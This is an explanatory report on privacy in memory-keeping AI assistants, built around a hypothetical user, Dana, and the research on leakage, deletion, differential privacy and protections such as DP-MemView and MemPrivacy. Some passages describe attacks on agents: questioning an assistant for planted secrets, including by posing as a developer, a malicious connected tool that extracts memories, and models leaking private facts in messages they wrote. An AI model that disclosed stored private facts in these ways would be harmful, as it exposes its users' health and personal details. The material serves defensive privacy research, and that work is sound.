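### Harmless entries that reveal something together

A larger memory can also bring together entries that were harmless when the assistant stored them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and mentions a booking code in another conversation. Later the user comes across a public directory, which shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together the three entries show that the user is going to counselling there on that date, and the assistant might reveal this when asked for a packing list.

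Yang and colleagues wrote 288 invented histories of this kind and checked that no single conversation gave the secret away. They ran each history through six memory systems, then gave the model Qwen3.5-9B an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts. When it received the complete history instead of a few retrieved memories, the share was 22.9%.

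Every history in the test contained a secret of this kind, so these rates don't show how common such combinations are in real memories. The model was also small and completed at most about a fifth of the tasks. A more capable model might reveal less, or it might be better at combining the clues.

A filter that checks each entry before storage may process a date, then a code, then a public listing, none of which warrants removal on its own. Rechecking the whole memory whenever a new entry arrives would be more effective but would take much more processing. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed the shared codes and other links between the conversations but left the service, place and date readable. Removing the links could change whether the model stated the secret. Numbered placeholders would preserve such links.

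### More tasks, more disclosures

Each message the assistant writes for Dana is another chance to tell someone too much. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each in memory. The models wrote messages on their behalf for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the researchers labelled some facts as necessary to share and others as inappropriate. They counted a fact as leaked if the model ever included it in a message where it was inappropriate.

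After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts it should sometimes have withheld. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. Other models leaked between 15% and 69% over five attempts. In one example, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the state had suspended the tenant's nursing licence, a kind of fact that is not on any standard redaction list.

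Part of the rise comes from the counting method, which keeps a fact on the list once it has leaked. That is still the right way to count from Dana's point of view, since a recipient can't unlearn a fact. Unlike a system built on differential privacy, an ordinary assistant keeps no running total of what it has revealed.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also varied the size of the memory directly, gradually adding facts GPT-5 should not share while keeping the number of facts it needed for each task the same. Leaks rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts GPT-5 included stayed about the same. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the leaks but also made the model leave out facts the recipient needed.

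One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5 both labelled the data and was tested on it, although the researchers kept only labels on which three simulated people with different attitudes to privacy agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticises the published data because many memories make sense only alongside others, and because a large share of the labels is missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

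The rise isn't inevitable either. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the same benchmark to compare a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version trained to judge which facts suit which recipient. After 48 tasks, the untrained version had leaked about 26% of the facts and the trained version less than 5%. Training seems to help more than instructions did, though this result comes from one small model on one benchmark.

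### Getting the memory out by asking

Someone who can't open the memory files may still be able to question the assistant that reads them. Dana's former partner, logged in with her password, could ask it what medicines she takes. Strangers can question an agent that answers messages from other people or shares one memory among several users.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions can recover. They planted random strings, resembling access codes, in 500 long chat histories and asked an assistant for the strings openly, indirectly or while posing as a developer. When the memory held the user's original messages, they recovered 73% of the strings from an assistant running on Gemma 3 12B and 70% from one running on GPT-4o-mini. With Gemma, the rate rose from 47% when the assistant retrieved one passage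 per question to about 90% when it retrieved six.

Storing a summary of key facts instead of the original messages cut the rates by about 60% on both models, to 29% and 28%. The assistants' score on ordinary questions about the user fell by only about five points. Shorter, one-sentence summaries lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 2% but left Gemma's at 27%.

This mainly helps protect secrets. A summary tends to drop random strings because they mean nothing, and to keep the facts that matter. In the same tests with Gemma, the share of ordinary facts the assistant could recall fell only from 44% to 43%. Summarising would therefore often remove Dana's access key but probably keep the fact that she has epilepsy. More than a quarter of the secrets also survived, so summarising doesn't replace a filter.

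*ADAM* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate attack that chooses its questions based on an estimate of what the memory contains. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that a malicious tool connected to the agent can also extract memories, even if the agent keeps each user's memory separate. This attack persists across sessions. It extracted up to 80% of the records when users could trigger it an unlimited number of times, and 47% after only 20 triggers. An agent connected to many apps can therefore leak its memory through them as well as through its chat window. None of these attacks can extract a password that a filter removed before storage, but everything the filter left in is exposed.

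### Recognisable months later

People's habits change slowly enough to link their records over time, even if a provider that pools memories replaces each user's code every month to prevent this. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, studied the calls and texts of 43,606 mobile phone customers over 35 weeks. The data contained no names or message text, only codes for the people involved, with the time, direction and length of each call.

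The researchers trained a neural network to turn a week of someone's activity into a profile. They then profiled one later week of a known person's activity and searched the earlier data for the closest profile, without using the codes to match.

| What the attacker has about the target | Identified one week later | Identified 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with other people | 15% | 6% |
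| The same, plus those people's own contacts | 52% | 24% |

Accuracy rose from 52% to 66% with 16 weeks of the target's data instead of one, but nearly all the improvement came in the first eight weeks. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network had learned people's weekly routines.

Dana's memory is closer to the first row, because it shows whom she talks to but rarely whom they talk to. A success rate of 6% after 20 weeks is low, but a random guess would be right about once in 43,606 tries. The attack also used no text, whereas Dana's memory mentions the Wednesday harp lessons. Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, matched accounts on different platforms by their owners' bursts of activity, and this too worked after long periods.

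Old records become less useful for recognising someone. Creţu and colleagues found that data further away in time added little and sometimes made the matches slightly worse. Deleting old entries would still help Dana, mostly by removing information about her. A diagnosis from two years ago is probably still accurate, even if her routine has changed.

### Deleting an entry and its copies

Suppose Dana discovers in March that the filter missed something in October, and deletes the entry. Chen and colleagues tested what remains after such a deletion. They planted strings in 50 chat histories, let the system write its summaries, and then removed the strings in different ways. When they removed a string only from the original messages, questions still recovered it from the summaries in about 20% of cases. The deletion did not lower that rate because it left the summaries unchanged.

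The figure fell to zero whenever the cleanup also removed the string from the summaries, whether by rewriting the affected summary from the cleaned messages, deleting it, or replacing the string with a marker.

The same applies to a better filter released later. If Screenpipe offered one next year, Dana would have to run it over her stored text and every summary and profile note made from that text. The software would then have to recompute the embeddings. She couldn't do this for copies on a provider's servers, because she depends on the provider to find them.

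The test covered only fifty histories, and a random string is the easiest thing to search for. A summary might turn Dana's question about carbamazepine into "avoids flashing lights for health reasons", which contains none of the words she would search for. The loop that Kaneko and colleagues found could also bring back a deleted fact. If the bus times and the twice-daily reminder remain in the memory, the assistant might assume the illness again, and Dana might confirm it without thinking.

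Deletion cannot undo some disclosures. If the assistant has already mentioned the neurology appointment in a message to the headteacher, deleting every record of the appointment from Dana's laptop will not remove the message from the school's inbox.

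## Would differential privacy give what redaction cannot?

If a provider's count of people asking about carbamazepine rises from 1,000 to 1,001 in the week that only Dana joined, a neighbour who sees the count could infer that she asked about it. Rounding the count doesn't reliably hide her. Differential privacy hides her by adding random noise to the count. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation publishes.

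### A noisy count

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one also contains one more person's data. Here, one includes Dana and the other doesn't. A randomised program K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of epsilon (ε) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including Dana's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is very weak.

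The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number x, positive or negative, drawn with this probability density:

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Each step away from zero makes a noise value less likely by a factor of e^ε. If the provider counts each user once, Dana can change the true count by at most 1. The distances from any published figure to 1,000 and to 1,001 differ by at most one step, so the figure's likelihood under the two counts differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

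At ε = 0.5, the published figure falls within 6 of the true count, or about 0.6% here, 95% of the time. If the neighbour knows that 1,000 other people asked and thinks it equally likely that Dana did or didn't, a published figure of 1,003 raises his estimate of the probability that she asked from 50% to 62%. No published figure could raise it above 62%.

### What the bound covers

The neighbour in this example already knew everything except the one fact he wanted, and differential privacy still limited how much he could learn about it. Redaction provides no comparable limit, because its protection depends on what the reader can look up, now or later.

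A differentially private result also stays protected whatever anyone does with it later. If a future language model combines the published count with a leaked customer list, the count still adds no more evidence about Dana than e^ε allows. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth write in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that virtually all the algorithms they discuss protect privacy even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The limit is looser for groups. If Dana and her daughter are both in the data, the evidence about whether the pair took part can reach a factor of e^(2ε).

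Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning things about Dana in other ways. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that nobody should learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because an attacker may have information from elsewhere. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* gives the example of an attacker who knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database supplies that average, the attacker can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

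Differential privacy therefore limits the added risk of taking part in a study. Suppose a study of other people's memories finds that most users who ask about carbamazepine and grapefruit take the drug. Anyone who reads Dana's question can then infer that she probably takes it too, even though she was not in the study. A former partner with her password can make the same inference from the raw entry, which is unchanged by any noise added to the study.

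### Too many accurate answers

Exact statistics can reveal individual records even if each number covers a group. Suppose a provider reports how many people in small groups have epilepsy:

- Ann and Bea: 1
- Bea and Cal: 1
- Ann, Bea and Cal: 2

None of these counts alone shows who is ill. But subtracting the second from the third shows that Ann is ill, and subtracting the first from the third shows that Cal is too, so Bea isn't.

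Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors don't prevent this. If a database holds one secret yes or no for each of n people and reports the number of yeses in somewhat more than n random groups, with errors much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost everybody's secret. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors of 10 or 20 would protect hardly anyone once the database had given enough answers. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting the total ε, which forces the noise on each answer to grow with the number of answers.

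The US Census Bureau tested this danger on its own 2010 census publications. It had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, after swapping the locations of some households to protect privacy. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt a record for each person from 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

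One census block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. Separate tables of race, age and sex, and Hispanic origin showed that he was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation and had software find a set of people that satisfied them all. They also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fitted the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people.

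Researchers had criticized earlier versions of this work. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the bureau had not compared its results with random guessing. The bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched a real person in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and estimated that 40.9% would match by chance. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that countless reconstructions were possible, each assigning different identities.

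In the later paper, Abowd and colleagues partly concede the point about chance. Using commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, the reconstruction inferred people's race and ethnicity correctly in 41.2% of attempts, while guessing the block's most common combination was correct in 45.9%. But that guess is always wrong for people whose combination is not the most common in their block. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at such people who were also the only person of their sex and age band in the block and lived where only one reconstruction was possible. An attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of these people with 95% accuracy. Abowd and colleagues also answer Muralidhar's objection for 97 million people by calculating how far possible reconstructions can differ and finding only one for those people's records.

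Ruggles and Van Riper still have a reasonable argument that reconstructing people's age, sex and race would do little harm, since these are often available elsewhere and few criminals would bother. That argument is less reassuring for a provider that publishes detailed tables about health questions.

The U.S. Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2026, however, the Department of Commerce banned the bureau from adding noise to new statistics. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that staff may now only make figures less detailed or, as a last resort, withhold them. The department's reason was that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trusted. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained in September that the order had indefinitely delayed the yearly estimates from the American Community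 Survey.

The ban is a choice about which drawbacks to accept, and it doesn't weaken the mathematics of differential privacy. K-anonymity also relies on reducing detail and suppressing data, and it can fail when someone combines releases. Abowd and colleagues, many of whom worked at the bureau, had concluded that the alternatives they tested, including suppression, either failed to protect people or damaged the figures needed to draw voting districts.

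### When the answer is about one person

A census can tolerate noise because adding or removing a few people hardly changes its results. A useful personal assistant, however, needs accurate facts about one person. If Dana asks whether she can eat grapefruit marmalade, the right answer depends on whether she takes carbamazepine, and the noise would hide that fact.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, makes the conflict easy to calculate. Suppose an insurance website asks Dana's assistant whether she takes the drug. The assistant reports the truth with probability:

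e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Otherwise it gives the opposite answer. The next table shows what the website should believe after hearing "yes" if, before asking, it thought there was a 1% chance that Dana took the drug.

| ε | Chance that the answer is true | Website's estimate after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |

At ε = 1, the insurer learns little, but the assistant gives a false answer 27% of the time, which could lead a pharmacist to make a dangerous mistake. At ε = 5, the answer is reliable enough for many purposes, but it also reveals a great deal.

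These figures are the best any design can achieve for a yes-or-no answer. If the assistant told the truth more often at the same ε, the two possible answers would be easier to distinguish than the definition permits. The assistant can still answer Dana exactly, because she already knows which medicines she takes, and add noise only to what it tells outsiders. But a pharmacist needs the exact fact, so Dana has to decide whether to share it.

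### A year of answers

The privacy loss also grows with each answer. If an assistant used fresh randomness for each answer at ε = 1, the insurer could ask its question 25 times and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 98% of the time.

Differential privacy has rules for adding up such losses. By simple addition, a release at ε = 0.1 every day for a year costs 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. Another rule, called advanced composition, gives a lower total in return for a small probability δ that the loss is larger than the total. For k releases it is:

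total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With k = 365, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 9.2 and 3.8, so the total is about 13. That is far below 36.5, but the evidence could still multiply an attacker's odds by about 440,000. These totals are worst-case limits, and an actual year of answers might reveal less.

If daily privacy losses simply add up, keeping the yearly total to 1 would leave 0.0027 for each day. A yes-or-no answer would then be true 50.07% of the time, which is too close to chance to be useful.

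An assistant can keep the privacy loss from growing each day by randomizing its answer once and repeating it. Repeating an answer reveals nothing new, so the loss stays at ε however often the insurer asks. But if that answer is false, the insurer receives the same false answer all year. When Dana's facts change, each new randomized answer also adds to the total loss.

### Counts over many users

With many users, the errors largely cancel. Suppose a million people each use randomised response at ε = 1 to report whether they take carbamazepine, and 10,000 of them do. About 27.4% of the answers will be "yes", and most of those will be false. Because the provider knows how often people's software reports falsely, it can estimate how many users take the drug, usually to within about 1,900 of the true 10,000. It would never learn with confidence whether any particular user does.

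If users trust the provider with their true answers, it can add Laplace noise once, to the total. At the same ε, the published total would be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. But the provider would hold everyone's answers in a central store, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

A running count is harder because the provider keeps publishing new totals. Dwork, Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum addressed this problem, which they called continual observation, in 2010. Suppose a provider updates its total every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and wants to keep ε at 1 for any single event. Dividing ε equally among all the published totals would give each one an error with a standard deviation of about 74,000. If the provider instead added noise to each ten-minute count and summed the results, the standard deviation would grow to only about 324 by the end of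 the year.

Their method stores noisy counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more intervals. To find the total after 13 intervals, the program adds the blocks covering intervals 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13. Each event falls in at most 16 blocks over the year, so each block gets ε = 1/16. Any total needs at most 15 blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise stays below 88.

This protects a single event, such as one question about carbamazepine. If Dana asks every week, someone could still detect the pattern unless the provider counts only her first question or adds enough noise to cover all of them. Developers who advertise differential privacy should therefore state whether they protect one event, one day of a user's activity or the user's whole history.

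Training a shared model on users' memories raises the same issue. A developer can limit how far each person's data may change the model at each step, add noise to the combined change and track the total ε. A model trained this way is unlikely to repeat Dana's entry about the harp lesson, because it would be almost the same model without her. It can still learn common patterns, such as how people phrase reminders. Differential privacy could also protect usage statistics, crash counts and the "anonymized insights" that Meta's Muse shares across its system, provided the company chooses a small ε for each user and doesn't also publish the exact figures.

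### A privacy budget for an agent's memory

Researchers have mostly applied formal privacy methods to searchable document collections, users' queries and training data. *MemPrivacy* (2026) points out that these methods don't adequately cover people who expect a hosted model to remember facts they give it. In *DP-MemView*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) have now designed a memory system with a differential privacy guarantee against one kind of outsider, an app that asks the user's agent questions.

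In their main example, a meal-planning app asks the agent for advice. The app can't read the memory or ask about diabetes directly, but if the agent keeps suggesting meals that are good for blood sugar, the app can work out that the user has diabetes. No single reply mentions diabetes, so a filter on the replies would have nothing obvious to delete.

Kim and colleagues protect four attributes in their experiments: type 2 diabetes, pregnancy, severe unsecured debt and recent involuntary job loss. For each attribute, someone lists every memory entry that might reveal it, alone or combined with other entries. An entry can be on several lists. Two memories count as neighbours if they differ only in the entries on one list. The guarantee therefore hides a fact about one person, whereas the census version hides whether a person is in the data.

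When the app sends a question, the system works through these steps:

1. It uses the question and the fixed layout of the memory to decide which entries to read, without looking at what they contain.
2. A trusted program scores several prewritten instructions, called views, on how well they suit the question and those entries. One view might ask for advice that takes blood sugar into account, and another might be entirely generic.
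3. The program picks a view at random, favouring high scores. The probability is proportional to e^(ε × score / 1.2).
4. The language model that writes the reply receives the question, the chosen view and the conversation so far, but never the memory.

Every choice uses some ε, and the system adds that amount to the total for each attribute whose list includes an entry the program read. If the program reads an entry that could point to both diabetes and debt, the system adds the amount to both totals. Each total has a fixed cap. If a choice would take any affected total over its cap, the system uses the generic view instead, which adds nothing because it doesn't depend on the memory.

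Kim and colleagues prove that the cap covers everything the app sees, even if the app chooses each question based on earlier replies. With a cap of 2, the conversation can multiply the app's odds that the user has diabetes by at most e², or about 7.4. An app that started with a 1% estimate could reach 6.9% at most. If two memories differ in both diabetes and debt, the limits for the two attributes add.

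The researchers built 320 pairs of invented memories. Each memory had 28 entries, and the two in a pair differed in only four to six of them, so that one person had the attribute and the other didn't. They trained a classifier to tell the two memories apart using 16 replies. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the classifier always ranks the pair correctly. A language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how well the replies gave the advice that the attribute called for and how often people without the attribute received advice meant for those with it.

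These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of three small models that wrote the replies:

| What shaped the reply | Classifier score | Suitable advice | Unsupported advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| Raw memory entries | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| Raw entries, then sensitive phrases deleted from the reply | 0.793 | 0.517 | 0.136 |
| Entries with every protected item masked | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.109 |
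| DP-MemView, fixed cost per choice | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| DP-MemView, budget planned in advance | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.175 |
| DP-MemView, but always taking the best-scoring view | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |

Deleting sensitive phrases from the replies barely helped, because the advice itself revealed the attribute. Masking hid the attribute completely, but only because the researchers masked every entry on the masking list, including entries that a filter for names and numbers would leave alone. The masked memory produced less suitable advice than no memory. Both versions of DP-MemView kept the classifier close to guessing. With memories adapted from public text and the other two models, the classifier scored between 0.464 and 0.563 against them, and the overall quality of their replies was higher than that of the systems using raw or filtered memory.

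The gain in personalisation is less impressive because unsupported advice rose almost as much as suitable advice. Compared with the generic view, the fixed-cost version raised suitable advice by 0.080 and unsupported advice by 0.075. With the budget planned in advance, the increases were 0.133 and 0.131. This comparison is rough because the judge used different checklists for the two scores. The gap between the two increases was also somewhat wider with the other models. Still, the most likely explanation is that the system often gave specific advice at random, whether or not the memory supported it.

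The arithmetic supports this reading. With a cap of 2 and three choices allowed per attribute, each choice uses 0.667 of the privacy budget. The best possible view is at most e^(0.667 / 1.2), or 1.74, times as likely to be chosen as the worst. Without the cap, eight choices over 16 questions used 5.33, so under the cap five of the eight fell back to the generic view. Always taking the best-scoring view gave the most suitable advice and little that was unsupported, but the classifier score rose to 0.754 and no finite ε applied.

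The privacy budget also doesn't refill. A meal planner that Dana used every day would use up three choices in less than a week, and after that it would receive only generic advice about anything related to the protected list. Resetting the budget each month would make the app useful again, but the privacy losses would add up from month to month. Two apps could combine their evidence, so they would need to share one budget for each attribute.

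The guarantee covers only entries on the attribute's list. For epilepsy, somebody would have to list Dana's question about grapefruit, the bus times, the stroboscope and the twice-daily reminder. Listing entries by meaning suits the problem better than matching text patterns, but any entry left off the list is still unprotected. The system must also choose which entries to read without consulting their contents, whereas most assistants search by comparing embeddings of the contents. Kim and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover such a search unless the search is private and the system counts its privacy loss toward the total.

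The trusted program must also be free of side channels. When the researchers let an observer see its highest internal score, a classifier based on that score reached 0.976. The design doesn't protect Dana from anyone who can open the raw memory, where the entries are unchanged.

### Adding noise to the text itself

If the provider's model needs the text of an entry, software on Dana's laptop could randomise the text before sending it. A simple version treats each word like a survey answer and sometimes replaces it with another word from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance of keeping the original is:

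e^ε / (e^ε + 49,999)

ε must be about 10.8 per word to keep half the words. Over a 40-word entry, that adds up to more than 430, even though half the words are wrong. Guaranteeing a small ε for the whole entry would make it even less useful to the assistant, because an entry about Dana's medicine would have to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as one about repairing a bicycle.

Researchers therefore often use a weaker guarantee, which makes words harder to tell apart the closer they are in meaning. A program might replace "harp" with "violin" and "physics" with "chemistry". The sentence stays readable, and a stranger would have more trouble finding Dana. But the program may also replace carbamazepine with lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, which leaves the illness exposed. A language model can instead paraphrase the passage, with randomness added to its choice of each word,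 but the privacy loss then adds up over the length of the paraphrase.

*DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to long documents that a user sends to a remote model. It splits a document into chunks, adds noise to each and carries a running memory from chunk to chunk, so that the model can gather information spread across the text. In tests with up to about a million tokens, it did substantially better than earlier private methods and than ordinary long-document methods given noisy text. These comparisons show that it handles noise better than those methods, but not that it matches a model that reads the original text.

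Even a small change to Dana's question about marmalade could make the answer wrong for her. Carbamazepine interacts with grapefruit, but lamotrigine isn't known to. If the software had replaced carbamazepine with lamotrigine, the remote model could have correctly answered the question it received and told Dana that the marmalade was safe.

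## What protects a remembering agent better than redaction alone?

Redaction and noise both alter the text, so the assistant loses some of the facts it needs. Other protections mostly leave the facts intact and limit what the recorder collects or where that information goes. They act at different points between Dana's screen and the headteacher's inbox. Acting early protects every later copy, but a protection applied later can take account of who is asking.

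### Recording less

Nobody can steal or subpoena an entry that the recorder never made. Computer History lets users limit what it records with either a blocklist, which excludes the apps they name, or an allowlist, which excludes all other apps. Vaughan recommends the allowlist because it is safer when people forget to update their settings. If Dana installs a seizure diary, Computer History will record it under a blocklist until she remembers to add it to the list, but won't record it under an allowlist. Browsers are harder to control by app, because the same window may show lesson plans in the morning and a pharmacy in the evening. Recall therefore lets users filter out individual websites as well as apps.

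Pausing helps only when users know that something sensitive is about to appear. OpenAI told Chronicle's users to pause it before meetings and when viewing anything they did not want it to remember. Dana can pause it before she opens a letter from her neurologist, but she can't predict when a friend's message about her seizures will appear on the screen. If she notices in time, Computer History lets her clear the last ten minutes, hour or day.

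OpenAI also told users not to record meetings or communications with other people without their consent. Asking gives bystanders a choice, which encryption and filters do not. Users can easily ask at the start of a meeting, but Dana can't ask every parent whose email she opens.

Microsoft's Pantheon app, which stores only what the user chooses to save, is a stricter version of the same idea. It is now called Context Vault, and users have to install it from the Microsoft Store, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as a cloud program with no launch date. If Microsoft releases it in that form, users will have to trust the provider with whatever they save.

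All these measures leave gaps in the agent's memory. If Dana keeps the pharmacy's website out, her assistant can't warn her about marmalade unless she tells it about the carbamazepine. The companies' instructions don't show how reliably people maintain their lists, remember to pause or ask permission.

### A locked store

The first version of Windows Recall kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft put the product on hold in June 2024, after the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed how an attacker could extract the screenshots, and relaunched it in April 2025 with a new design.

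Microsoft says Windows now encrypts each screenshot with its own key. It also encrypts the embeddings that Recall uses for search, so a thief who copies them cannot turn them back into text. A security chip protects the keys and ties them to the user's face or fingerprint sign-in. Decryption and search take place in an enclave, an area of memory that the PC isolates even from administrators. When Dana searches, the enclave releases only what she asked for, and after a while she has to sign in again. Recall does all of this on the PC and sends no screenshots to Microsoft.

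By April 2026, Hagenah had tested the new design and published a second tool, which could extract screenshots and their text once the user had unlocked Recall. It collected them after decryption, from the ordinary program that displays them outside the enclave, so it didn't have to break the encryption, which he considers sound. The tool needed no administrator rights and only had to run under the user's own account, as malware often does. Hagenah also reported that he could extract screenshots and some metadata without the face or fingerprint check.

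Microsoft reviewed his report for about a month and closed it on 3 April because it judged that the behaviour fitted Recall's documented design. A spokesperson said that the demonstrated access did not "represent a bypass of a security boundary", according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. The spokesperson added that time limits and protection against rapid repeated queries reduce the impact of malicious queries.

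Microsoft and Hagenah disagree about what counts as an intruder. In its 2024 description, Microsoft already classed the display program as untrusted, and it claimed only that the time limit "restricts" malware that tries to ride along with a user's sign-in. On that view, Recall protects Dana from other people who use the PC, and a program running under her account is treated much like Dana herself. Hagenah argues that the strong vault is of limited use if such a program can wait for her to sign in.

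Whoever is right, Recall protects its data well while the laptop is locked and much less once it is unlocked. It is still safer than Computer History, whose plain-text summaries can be read at any time by any program running under Dana's account. Encryption also does little against someone who can unlock the store the normal way. Microsoft accepts a PIN as a fallback, so a former partner who knows Dana's PIN might get in, as might police if she unlocks the laptop for them.

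The protection also requires suitable hardware. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

Short retention limits the damage from a break-in. Hagenah's tool could reach old recordings as well as new ones, so a single intrusion exposes whatever the user has kept. At Computer History's rate of 48 summaries per eight-hour day, a year of about 250 working days would leave 12,000 summaries. Deleting them after 30 days would leave about 1,000. Short retention also limits what a court can obtain, but the deletion must cover the summaries and embeddings as well as the raw recordings. The drawback is that Dana could no longer ask in December about something she did in October.

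### Placeholders that only the laptop can undo

Encryption on the laptop does not protect an entry once the assistant sends it to a model in a data centre. *MemPrivacy*, published in May 2026, describes a system that hides private values from the cloud and restores them afterwards.

A small model on the user's device reads each message and marks the private items. It gives each one a type and one of four levels:

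| Level | Examples | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary preferences and habits | Leaves them readable |
| 2 | Names, contact details, details that can identify someone in combination | Replaces them, if the user chooses |
| 3 | Health, finances, precise movements | Replaces them, if the user chooses |
| 4 | Passwords, verification codes, access keys | Replaces them |

The device replaces each item with a numbered placeholder that shows the item's type, and it stores the original in a local database. The cloud service builds and searches the memory using the placeholders. When the service replies, the device replaces each placeholder with the original, so the user sees normal text.

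The researchers tested this with three existing memory systems, using 615 questions about invented users. A language model judged whether the answers were correct:

| What the cloud received | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Asterisks in place of private items, with nothing restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| Numbered masks that did not show the type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
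| Typed placeholders, restored on the device | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |

On these questions and a second set, the typed placeholders lowered accuracy by 0.71 to 1.60 percentage points, compared with 8 to 42 for the asterisks. Some of that gap is inevitable, because an assistant can't state an email address it has permanently lost. The untyped masks are a fairer comparison, and they lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

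The system works best when the cloud model doesn't need to know what a masked value is. The model can turn "remind me to take [MEDICINE_1] at eight" into a reminder without knowing the medicine. But it can't tell Dana whether grapefruit marmalade is safe with [MEDICINE_1], because that depends on the medicine. For such questions, she would need to use a model on her laptop or reveal the medicine's name to the cloud model. The system allows a broader version of the second option by letting users mask only level 4. That cut the accuracy loss to at most 0.89 points, but the cloud then receives health facts in plain text.

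The protection also depends on how well the detector works. On a score that combines catch rate and precision and gives partial credit, the best MemPrivacy model reached 86% on its own benchmark and 94% on a second, less dense set of conversations. The best general models reached 78% and 92%. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored only 35.5% on the first benchmark, partly because it covers eight types and half the benchmark is in Chinese. These detection scores were the study's measure of privacy. They are evidence of how many private items reach the cloud, but they don't show what an attacker could infer from the text around the placeholders.

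In Dana's case, the harp lesson would probably count as a level 1 habit and stay readable. The provider would still know whose account it was, and a question about [MEDICINE_1] and grapefruit still suggests a small group of medicines. The placeholders don't protect her from someone who opens the laptop either, because the local database holds all the originals in one place.

### An attacker and an editor

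Staab and colleagues had measured what GPT-4 could infer about Reddit users, and in 2025 they used the same ability as a defence. In their method, a language model first infers attributes such as occupation and location from a text, as an attacker would, and identifies the clues behind each guess. The model then rewrites those clues. The two steps repeat until the model can no longer infer the attributes or the program reaches a set limit.

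After the attacker uses "the only school in a valley town of 900" to guess where Dana lives, the editor might replace that phrase in her entry with "school."

Krčo and colleagues tested the method in RAT-Bench with four different lists of attributes to hide. The figures are the shares of people who could still be re-identified:

| Attributes the method tried to hide | Stated plainly | Written oddly | Only implied |
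|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 that the benchmark used | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten more | 8% | 18% | 10% |
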